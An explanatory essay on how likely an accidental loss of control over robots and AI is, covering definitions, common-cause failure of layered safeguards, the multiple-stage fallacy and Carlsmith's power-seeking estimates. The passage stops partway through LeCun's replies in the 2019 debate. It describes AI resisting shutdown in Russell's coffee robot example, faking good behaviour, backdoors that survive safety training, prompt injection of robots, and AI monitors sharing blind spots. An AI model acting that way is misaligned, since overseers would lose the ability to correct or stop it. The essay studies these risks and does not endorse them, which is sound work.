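# Accidental loss of control over robots, and how its likelihood compares with misuse and economic pressure

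## What would count as losing control of robots by accident?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically on them under software control, such as a welding arm, a warehouse cart, a driverless car, a drone or some weapons. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried in the early days of computing that machines might escape human control, and researchers still disagree about how that could happen. Some think that losing control by accident would take a long chain of separate design errors, and that the likelier danger is that people will misuse robots or give them power because of competition. Others reply that one mistaken objective might be enough, or that the errors in the chain could share a cause. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "losing control" has several meanings.

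Two invented cases show how much those meanings differ. In the first, a robotic arm in a car plant makes its usual movement while a technician is kneeling inside the safety fence, and it crushes the technician. The danger ends when a colleague hits the emergency stop. In the second, a delivery company runs ten thousand wheeled robots from one control room, and one morning the robots stop accepting commands. They keep driving and recharge themselves at public sockets. The company's engineers cannot log in and don't know how to call the fleet back, although the robots have hurt nobody so far.

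The car plant incident is a malfunction: a robot did something its operators did not intend, and the harm ended when the robot stopped. The delivery fleet is a case of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system and have no clear way to regain that ability. A takeover is loss of control on a scale that leaves machines with decisive power over a society. Ten thousand delivery robots fall far short of that. The police could probably track them down one at a time, so some definitions of loss of control would exclude the fleet.

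People use "loss of control" to mean several different things, and not only in English. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, the Chinese term can mean that a thing no longer runs by its rules, or that people can no longer manage it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at how other industries use the phrase. In road safety it can refer to a car leaving its driver's intended path, and in aviation to a remote pilot being unable to command a drone. Military documents sometimes use it for an adversary gaining control of an autonomous weapon.

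### Definitions in AI policy

The definitions with legal and political weight come from AI policy, and their drafters had AI models in mind rather than robots. The European Commission presents the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, as a way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. (General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots.) According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that developers who follow the Code must always assess. The Code defines it as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also lists control of physical systems, which can include robots, among the capabilities that can give rise to such risks.

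Stix and colleagues point out that the Code's wording leaves open whether people could regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts, has a stricter definition, under which the systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining it must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The delivery fleet would meet the Code's definition on its first morning, but it would meet the report's only if rounding up the robots proved that difficult. The working definition above combines the abilities named in the Code with the Singapore condition. It covers any system, because people can also lose control of a robot that runs an old-fashioned program and have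 no clear way to regain it.

Severe cases vary widely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the difference between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". It notes that impossible recovery need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive at the margins of a world it no longer ran. Stix and colleagues use three degrees. A deviation does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be. They derived these degrees by plotting twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, with economic damage as a rough proxy for both. The crushed technician is a deviation on this scale because they set out to measure threats to a nation. They leave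 human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. A takeover that left everybody alive but powerless therefore has no obvious place on their scale, which is one reason to keep "takeover" as a separate term.

"Malfunction" is sometimes used broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, and Stix and colleagues treat an AI with the wrong goals as one kind of malfunction. From here on, the word refers only to the narrow kind, in which stopping the robot ends the harm.

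Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature never explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Under this definition, control always belongs to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. This is useful for thinking about robots, which thieves and enemies can steal. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if there is enough disruption. Chin and colleagues therefore conclude that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and that AI far below superhuman ability can bring it about. That may well be true, but the definition is too wide to help much in judging how likely a robot takeover is, since it would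 also cover a few hundred stalled driverless taxis blocking the way to a hospital.

### Active and passive loss of control

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) contains Bengio and colleagues' fullest account of how people might lose control of AI. It describes passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems and then stop supervising them. They may stop because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, or because they trust the system. Psychologists call such complacency automation bias and have recorded many cases of it. If the delivery company let software plan its routes, buy its robots and schedule its repairs for ten years, until no one on the staff could do these jobs, the managers would be unable to take back control of the company even though nothing was resisting them.

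In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Bengio and colleagues distinguish cases where somebody designed or instructed the system to behave this way from cases where nobody did. Most research has focused on the second kind, and the 2026 edition limits its main discussion to active scenarios.

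The silent fleet could fit neither description. A faulty update might have wiped the access keys, leaving the engineers with the same ten thousand unresponsive robots even though the robots had not resisted control and nobody had trusted them blindly. Stix and colleagues use the term "pure malfunction" for a failure not caused by an AI having the wrong goals. They argue that such failures could still set off a loss of control after researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the objectives people intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) also accept that a merely unpredictable AI could be out of control. They leave that case out of their assessment because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from.

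This report defines a takeover by who ends up with the power, even if it takes forty years. Other work links the term to speed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies an engineering method for analysing accidents, contrasts a quick, overt takeover with a slow build-up of weaknesses that ends with a triggering event. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and equates sudden loss of control with AI takeover.

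### Three routes, and where intent comes in

People who write about AI risks long divided them into accidents, in which a system does something nobody wanted, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in the online magazine *Lawfare* that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added a third, structural risk, for the ways a technology changes the incentives and environment of everyone who uses it.

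The three routes to loss of control follow that division. The accidental route covers unintended losses caused by errors in design, training or operation. The deliberate route covers losses that people cause on purpose by seizing, hijacking, weaponising or releasing machines. The economic route covers losses that result from many separate decisions to hand work and authority to machines because rivals are doing so. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call the slow form of this process gradual disempowerment.

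Active loss of control corresponds only roughly to the first two routes, and passive loss to the economic one. For example, if operators under no competitive pressure stop watching a reliable machine out of misplaced trust, they have made an error of operation, so their loss of control is both passive and accidental.

Intent is harder to apply as a test, because people make deliberate choices at nearly every stage of a robot's life. At the delivery company, an engineer might build the software to ignore shutdown commands. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar case, in which one motivated person tells a sufficiently capable AI to resist interference and disregard later requests. Managers might deploy the fleet knowing that the remote stop often fails. A dispatcher might command the robots to blockade a competitor's depot. Control room staff might see robots straying from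 their routes and not stop them, because a halt would lose the company a day's orders.

All of these people made a choice, but only the engineer's case is deliberate loss of control, because only the engineer wanted people to lose control of the machines. The dispatcher's case is misuse, because the robots still obey. If the managers' gamble or the control room's delay ends in a fleet that nobody can recall, the loss is accidental, however much blame they deserve. If any deliberate act along the way were enough to make a loss deliberate, almost no losses would be accidental, because somebody always chose to switch the robot on.

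### Four hard cases

A thief might be able to take over an AI-driven delivery robot without breaking into anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database and an AI agent that reads them acts against its user. A robot with a camera might read such instructions from a poster. This counts as misuse because a person intended it, although it also fits the wording of a malfunction, since the robot does something its operator did not intend and stops when somebody lifts it off the pavement. If the thief permanently locks the company out of the whole fleet, it counts as loss of control by the deliberate route. Bengio and colleagues would disagree, because they require that nobody be in control, and the thief is. But Chin and colleagues' first point applies here, so the control that matters is that of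 the people responsible for the machine. Neither the thief nor a dictator with an obedient robot army has produced a takeover in the sense used here, because a person still holds the power.

Next, suppose an army deploys an autonomous gun and it fires on the army's own soldiers, which the generals did not intend. This is a malfunction if the crew can cut the power. If they can't, and have no other way to regain command, it is an accidental loss of control. The loss of control would be deliberate if an enemy had tampered with the gun's software, or if a commander had sent it out with instructions to accept no recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows for the commander's case when it warns that people could lose control through their own decision to release highly autonomous AI.

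The firm that knowingly skips a safety test is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Chin mentions Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's taxonomy of AI risks, which has a separate class for "willful indifference". Competition often contributes too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Still, the firm hoped its robots would work, and skipping a test is different from handing authority to a machine. The case is therefore classed here as accidental, with competition as a contributing cause. This choice affects the whole comparison, because the accidental route becomes much narrower, and much less likely, if "accident" covers only honest mistakes by careful engineers and excludes cutting corners.

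The last case is an AI that forms the aim of disempowering people although no person gave it that aim. This counts as accidental unless somebody trained or told the AI to do it, even though people would not ordinarily call a machine's plot against its makers an accident. Uuk and colleagues define "unintentional" in a footnote as meaning that no human intended the loss of control, whatever the AI may be aiming at. Chin similarly argues that a catastrophic AI would not need intentions at all, only enough competence to make and carry out plans. Much of the dispute over likelihood is about this case, because it is the one in which a single error at the start might be followed by a great deal of competent behaviour.

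### From fixed programs to trained machines

The first industrial robot, the Unimate, began work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961, where it lifted hot metal castings by replaying movements stored on a magnetic drum. For decades most factory robots worked in much the same way, with an engineer specifying each motion and a fence keeping people out of reach. Developers now increasingly control robots with foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, took in a camera image and an instruction in plain English and produced the arm's next movement much as a chatbot produces the next word. The change is far from complete, even in robots that make headlines. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human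 record. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that it followed a pre-mapped track in its own lane with a support crew behind it.

In the Unimate's day, a design error was something like a wrong position on the drum or a gap in the fence, which an engineer could find and fix. A trained robot may have no faulty line of code to find. The Oxford Internet Institute once published the example of a driverless car trained in Germany and put among cars trained in Italy, where an ordinary crossing could become lethal even though every part worked. The kind of control has changed as well. Uuk and colleagues borrow a scale from computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that runs from explicit control, in which a machine follows orders to the letter, to systems that apply common sense or model what the speaker probably wants. The caged arm needed only explicit control. A household robot told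 to "clear the table" has to guess whether that includes the half-finished jigsaw. A design error can now be a tendency to guess badly, which may not show until the robot meets a table unlike those in its training. Copies of one model also share its tendencies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI agents built on the same model may fail together, though it adds that evidence from systems in use is still limited. A shared model also lets a manufacturer correct every robot with a single update, as long as the robots still accept updates.

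## Would an accidental uprising need a long chain of errors?

Several well-known writers have claimed that robots could take over by accident only after a long run of mistakes. They give different reasons, some better than others.

Rodney Brooks, who directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and chaired the robot maker iRobot, gave an early version of this argument in a 2002 Salon interview, *Flesh, robots and God*. The interviewer asked how likely people were to create monsters like the robot gunslinger that becomes a real killer in the film *Westworld*. Brooks replied that nobody would build a super-intelligent robot from scratch. Engineers would build robots one after another over several decades, decide which traits they liked, and put controls on any that got "uppity". On this view, a dangerous fault would have to survive many rounds of correction.

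When the interviewer brought up a fiendish genius building a Frankenstein robot, Brooks compared it to somebody building a 747 in a backyard. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a lone villain could deliberately build such a robot, but it doesn't rule out an accident at a large company. A robot company with resources like Boeing's could make mistakes on projects that no hobbyist could afford.

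In Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won’t Ever Happen*, P. W. Singer, who wrote the 2009 book on military robots *Wired for War*, named four preconditions for an uprising. The machines would need some sense of self-preservation or ambition, which Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador later argued machines have no reason to acquire. The machines would also have to stop depending on humans, humans would have to leave out failsafe controls, and the machines would have to gain all these advantages by surprise.

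Singer thought that none of the conditions on his list held in 2009. Armies were building robots to be sent out and destroyed, and a Global Hawk drone that could take off and fly by itself still needed a person to fuel it. But he had doubts about the list. A brilliant AI might find a way around an off switch, and an army would not want a switch that an enemy could easily reach. People would probably notice semi-super-intelligent robots and push back before super-intelligent ones arrived, though by the end events might move too quickly for anyone to notice. According to the blog post *Life Imitating Art* (2009), the version of the list that Singer wrote for *Slate* has superhuman intelligence in place of surprise.

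In 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield described the risk as a chain of five "ifs". There would be a problem if people built an AI equal to a human, if that AI came to understand fully how it worked, if it then improved itself into a super-intelligent AI, if the super-AI started to consume resources, whether accidentally or maliciously, and if people failed to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was improbable, though not impossible. The science writer Michael Shermer quotes this passage in *Apocalypse A.I.* (2017) and argues that every such doomsday scenario involves "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", so a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse.

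Shermer's other arguments are weaker. He argued that AI had developed much more slowly than people predicted, but later progress has weakened that argument. He also argued that apocalyptic predictions have a success rate of zero, which is true, but if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

### The claim as a list of conditions

Put together, these versions give six conditions for an accidental takeover:

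1. People build machines capable enough to take power from them.
2. The machines have an aim that sets them against people, such as staying switched on or gathering ever more resources.
3. The makers miss this aim, or fail to remove it, in every earlier model.
4. The machines can fuel, repair and replace themselves without human help.
5. People cannot switch the machines off.
6. All this happens too fast or too quietly for people to respond.

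Only some of the conditions for an accidental uprising are errors. An unintended harmful aim is a design error. Failing to catch it in testing is also an error, as is leaving out an off switch. But machines could become very capable, or able to maintain themselves, without anyone making a mistake. Companies are working towards both, and a firm whose robots could repair one another would advertise it. Surprise is only partly an error, since it depends both on how closely people are watching and on how fast the technology moves.

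A missing capability protects people only until somebody develops it. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) told readers to relax because AI with intentions of its own was still so far off. That may have been a fair point in 2014, but it holds only until such AI exists. An off switch, in contrast, is supposed to work however clever the machine becomes.

The conditions may not all be independent. Stuart Russell argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it. If so, Winfield's last "if" mostly follows from the earlier ones. A failure of testing may not be a separate condition either, since a machine able to take power might also be able to pass a test it ought to fail. A list of six conditions could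 therefore contain far fewer than six independent ones.

### Five safeguards and a shared weakness

In a conjunctive argument, an outcome is unlikely because several conditions must all be true. Multiplying their probabilities makes the combined probability small, but how small depends heavily on whether the conditions are independent.

Suppose the delivery company with ten thousand robots has five safeguards, meaning things that prevent or stop harmful behaviour. It tests its software before release, limits the robots' speed, runs a program that watches for odd behaviour, has a remote stop, and keeps a human supervisor in the control room. Suppose too that each safeguard fails in 10% of the cases where the company needs it, and that the failures have nothing to do with one another. The chance that all five fail in the same case is

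0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. This is the sort of number that makes an accidental uprising sound absurd.

Now add a condition that affects every safeguard. It is present in only 2% of cases, but when it is present each safeguard fails 80% of the time. To keep the comparison fair, each safeguard should still fail in 10% of cases overall, so it has to do slightly better than before in the other 98%. If q is its failure rate in those ordinary cases, then

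0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × q = 0.1, which gives q = 0.084 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.0857.

Within each kind of case the failures are still independent, so the chance that all five fail is

0.02 × 0.8⁵ + 0.98 × 0.0857⁵ ≈ 0.0065536 + 0.0000045 ≈ 0.00656.

That is about 0.66%, or one case in 152. All five safeguards now fail together about 650 times as often as before, although each one is as reliable as it was. The shared condition is present in more than 99.9% of these joint failures. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when one condition makes several safeguards fail at once.

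The company could easily overlook the problem. An inspector who tested each safeguard separately would measure a 10% failure rate in both versions. Even an inspector who tested them in pairs would find only that two safeguards fail together in 2% of cases instead of 1%, which is a correlation of about 0.11 on a scale where 1 means that they always fail together. The difference becomes dramatic only when the safeguards pile up:

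| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 92 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 152 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 466 |

Adding more safeguards of the same kind would help very little here. A sixth would cut the chance of total failure from 0.66% to 0.52%. A less reliable safeguard, one that failed 30% of the time, would cut it to 0.20% if the shared condition did not affect it.

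The 2% and the 80% are invented, and with other numbers the gap could be much smaller or even larger. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) work through the two extremes, in which safeguards fail independently or always fail together. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, they fail once in ten cases, and a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time would be safer.

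Large numbers of robots complicate the picture further. A disjunctive argument holds that an outcome is likely because any one of several conditions would produce it. Take 1,000 independent systems, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of total safeguard failure. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. So "one in 100,000" is much less comforting as a figure for each system than as a figure for the world.

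If each of the 1,000 systems instead has its own shared condition, separate from the others, and the 0.66% chance of total failure worked out above, at least one total failure is almost certain, and the average is between six and seven. If a single condition hits all 1,000 systems at once, as a bad update to a common model might, the average is the same, but the chance of any total failure is only about 2.5%. When that condition does occur, some 330 systems lose all their safeguards together. That looks much more like the start of a loss of control than half a dozen scattered failures, which a society can learn from.

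### What could defeat every safeguard at once?

A rushed schedule could weaken several safeguards at once. If the delivery company brings its launch forward by three months, the same decision shortens the testing, leaves the monitoring program half finished and puts badly trained staff in the control room. Nobody has measured how often this happens to robot safeguards, but Dung and Mai discuss a related problem in AI. They use "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. They list unwillingness to accept this loss among seven conditions that could make current and proposed AI alignment techniques fail.

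Dung and Mai check seven such techniques against the seven conditions. The three that are easy to adopt are training a model on human ratings of its answers, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weaknesses. Each could fail, for example, if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, or if judging a piece of work were about as hard as doing it. A company in a hurry will presumably choose these easy techniques, so its safeguards could all fail together. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they reason about the techniques rather than test them. They do cite one experiment, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, in which a model's hidden trigger for bad behaviour survived three standard kinds of safety training combined.

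Dung and Mai also find that two of the other techniques have almost complementary weaknesses. In one, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and in the other, engineers find and adjust a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. If developers could make the two work together, the combination would cover nearly every condition on the list, but nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice.

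Safeguards could also fail together because they all rely on the same AI model. A robot maker might use one foundation model to control the robot, a copy to monitor it for odd behaviour, and another copy to grade its safety tests. The copies would probably share the original's blind spots. Using models from different companies should help, but there is a fair amount of evidence that it helps less than people hope.

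Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. In one unusual case, models from Google and from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Using one of these models to check the other would have added little protection against errors.

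Kim and colleagues also used models to judge other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. This is worrying for plans to have AI supervise robots, since the supervisor would be most likely to miss the errors it would make itself.

In more recent work, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar pattern. The errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, nearly double the 0.11 in the worked example. They estimate that the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula, which divides the number of judges by one plus the correlation times the number of other judges, gives the same result: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those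 from different companies.

Even that way of counting can overstate how much protection a set of safeguards gives. By the same formula, the delivery company's five safeguards are also worth about 3.5 independent ones. But 3.5 independent safeguards would all fail together roughly once in 2,900 cases, whereas the company's five do so once in 152. The average correlation is a poor guide to how often all the safeguards fail at once, because that depends on how the errors cluster. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that errors shared by most of the judges affected a vote differently from errors concentrated in a smaller group.

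The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions about real events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, and the models may have seen the answers to some questions in training.

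All this evidence concerns models that answer questions, but a robot's safeguards need not all be models. A mechanical speed governor or a switch that cuts the battery makes no judgments that could be wrong in the same way as the software's. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates layered protection with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections a great deal although none is perfect. Much of their value comes from working in quite different ways. Robot makers can copy this more easily than chatbot makers can, because they can physically limit a robot's motors and batteries.

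The most troubling single cause that could defeat several safeguards at once is the machine itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI that sought power would be trying to, and it could work against the tests, the monitor and the off switch together. Ordinary estimates of component reliability would then be little use, because they come from components that nobody was trying to defeat. This danger depends on such an AI existing, so it doesn't add to the risk from simpler machines, such as a badly programmed welding arm.

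### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can mislead people even when the errors have no shared causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many stages leading to an outcome, give each a moderate probability, multiply them, and conclude that the outcome is very unlikely. This method makes almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that have happened.

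The wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* goes through the standard example, which comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to about 1.6% at most. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures he had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump went on to win. According to the entry, 2% may still have been a reasonable guess in advance. The likelier mistake was to think that Trump would still face even odds at each remaining stage after passing the first four.

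Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes in estimates that multiply the chances of many stages. People multiply the wrong probabilities, because each one should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, and few people manage to imagine how much that would change their minds. They also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to make Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the convention, unnecessary. Finally, people avoid extreme numbers, so adding stages always lowers the total, and even ten stages at 80% each come to only 11%.

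Winfield's five "ifs" can support either a negligible risk or a serious one, depending on how much the earlier ones raise the chance of the later ones. Suppose a sceptic gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent. The chance of all five is then 0.032%, or about one in 3,000. But an AI that fully understands how it works is fairly likely to be able to improve itself, and a super-intelligent one is fairly likely to be able to avoid being unplugged. If the first "if" stays at 20% and each of the others rises to 80% once the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five is 8.2%. These percentages are made up, and Winfield gave none.

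Multiplying probabilities is still a valid way to calculate the chance that every step in a chain happens, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Jeff Kaufman defends the method on these grounds in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In an earlier post, he had estimated the chance that people frozen after death could be revived, which Yudkowsky called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed the earlier steps had gone well, that there was only one realistic path to revival, and that he had wanted the estimate to come out high. He added that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. He conceded that it is very hard to properly imagine being in a world where several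 surprising things have already happened.

A more recent exchange raised the same issue about AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. The estimate included five ways to avoid that outcome: nobody builds superintelligence (10%), ordinary training makes it safe (70%), better methods make it safe (70%), people see the danger and shut it down (60%), or it proves unable to defeat humanity (20%). Multiplying the chances that each of these fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%. The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, because each figure assumed that the earlier protections had failed.

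Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so is not enough. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, and people have also missed the warnings, then alignment is probably very hard and institutions are probably weak, so a general feeling that things usually work out is no longer a sound guide. Harms also objected that the list left out other ways to lose control, such as slow disempowerment by competition. I think Harms is right about the method, but a better method would not automatically produce Harms's far gloomier view.

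Harms's example uses the same trick to make disaster look likely. In it, humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year. That estimate looks modest, but applying it to every year implies a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

Disjunctive arguments are prone to the reverse error, overestimating the total probability. Someone who lists ten routes to a robot takeover, gives each a cautious-sounding 5%, and adds them up will get 50%. If the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total should be at most 5%. Adding also counts some futures twice when the routes overlap. Kaufman gives the example of a person who puts the chance of war at 50%, and the chances of war with Russia and of war with China at 50% each. Those figures are consistent only if any war would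 be against both. The reverse error is harder to catch in practice because people tend to say that things could go wrong in many ways without giving numbers.

### A long chain that does not give a tiny number

Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to do the multiplication in full. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that by 2070 AI would seek power that nobody meant it to have and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. The report considers systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with an understanding of what power would do for them. These systems need not be robots, although Carlsmith mentions armed drones and robots among the means they might use.

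The argument has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on the earlier ones being true. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave their own probabilities, which Carlsmith published in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
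|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
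| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's six uncertain steps therefore multiply to about 5%, or one in twenty. A takeover needs only the first five, which multiply to 5.4%. The product stays well above one in 100,000 because no single premise seemed very unlikely to Carlsmith given the earlier ones. Like the roboticists' list, the premises include more than errors. The first two concern capability and incentives, and the last is a judgement about value. Only the middle three involve people failing to build, deploy or correct the systems safely. For anyone who accepts the first two, Carlsmith's remaining figures give about 10%.

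In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A revision that large can come from small changes to the individual premises, because their probabilities are multiplied. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the result. Carlsmith acknowledged that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and that high-end guesses for every premise gave about 40%.

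In the original report, Carlsmith also warns of problems with the method. People may fail to imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate the later ones, having many premises may make the final estimate too low, and a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only weak support for the estimate, because he had the first answer in mind and was trying to be consistent.

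The superforecasters' estimates provide a slightly better check. Multiplying their median answers gives 0.2%, but their direct estimate for all six premises together was 1%, five times as high. Part of the gap may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of everyone's products. Still, a higher direct estimate is what we would expect if Yudkowsky's criticism is right.

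Others object to how the argument is structured. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* says that the way Carlsmith divides up the risk may push estimates down, and mentions a similar worry from Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought it might be more natural to treat the risk disjunctively. Any conjunction can be reversed. If disaster requires six things to go wrong, any one of them going right prevents it. But safety can also be described as a long chain, in which developers must solve alignment, rivals must adopt the solution and nobody careless may get there first. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to the commenter like a lot of confidence.

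Winfield, however, argued in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014) that describing a scenario in detail makes people take it more seriously than the evidence warrants. He compared worrying about runaway AI to worrying about the misuse of faster-than-light travel. Carlsmith had some of the same doubt about his own scenario, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

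The table also shows that the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the difficulty of building safe systems. Their final estimate was still much lower than his because they thought that even after a trillion dollars of damage, there was only a 5% chance of people losing power for good. They expected serious errors but trusted people to correct them, which is closer to what Brooks said in 2002 than to Winfield's chain of "ifs".

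## Could one mistaken objective be enough?

If a single wrong objective gave a capable machine reason to hide its faults and prevent people from switching it off, most of the conditions for an accidental takeover would stem from that one error. Several leading AI researchers publicly debated this in 2019, and much of the later work develops points raised then.

### The 2019 dispute

The dispute began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Intelligence and the drive to dominate went together in human evolution because clever primates could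 use their intelligence to gain status. However, orangutans are intelligent and mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. AI never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for it to have a survival instinct. They were more worried about AI weapons and lost jobs.

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument that followed. One commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed out that the people who worry about power-seeking AI do not assume it has any instinct. An AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it could make no money while off.

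Stuart Russell then gave a simpler example, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance of being switched off, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing that button, even though nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

LeCun had five replies:

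1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
2. People would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms.
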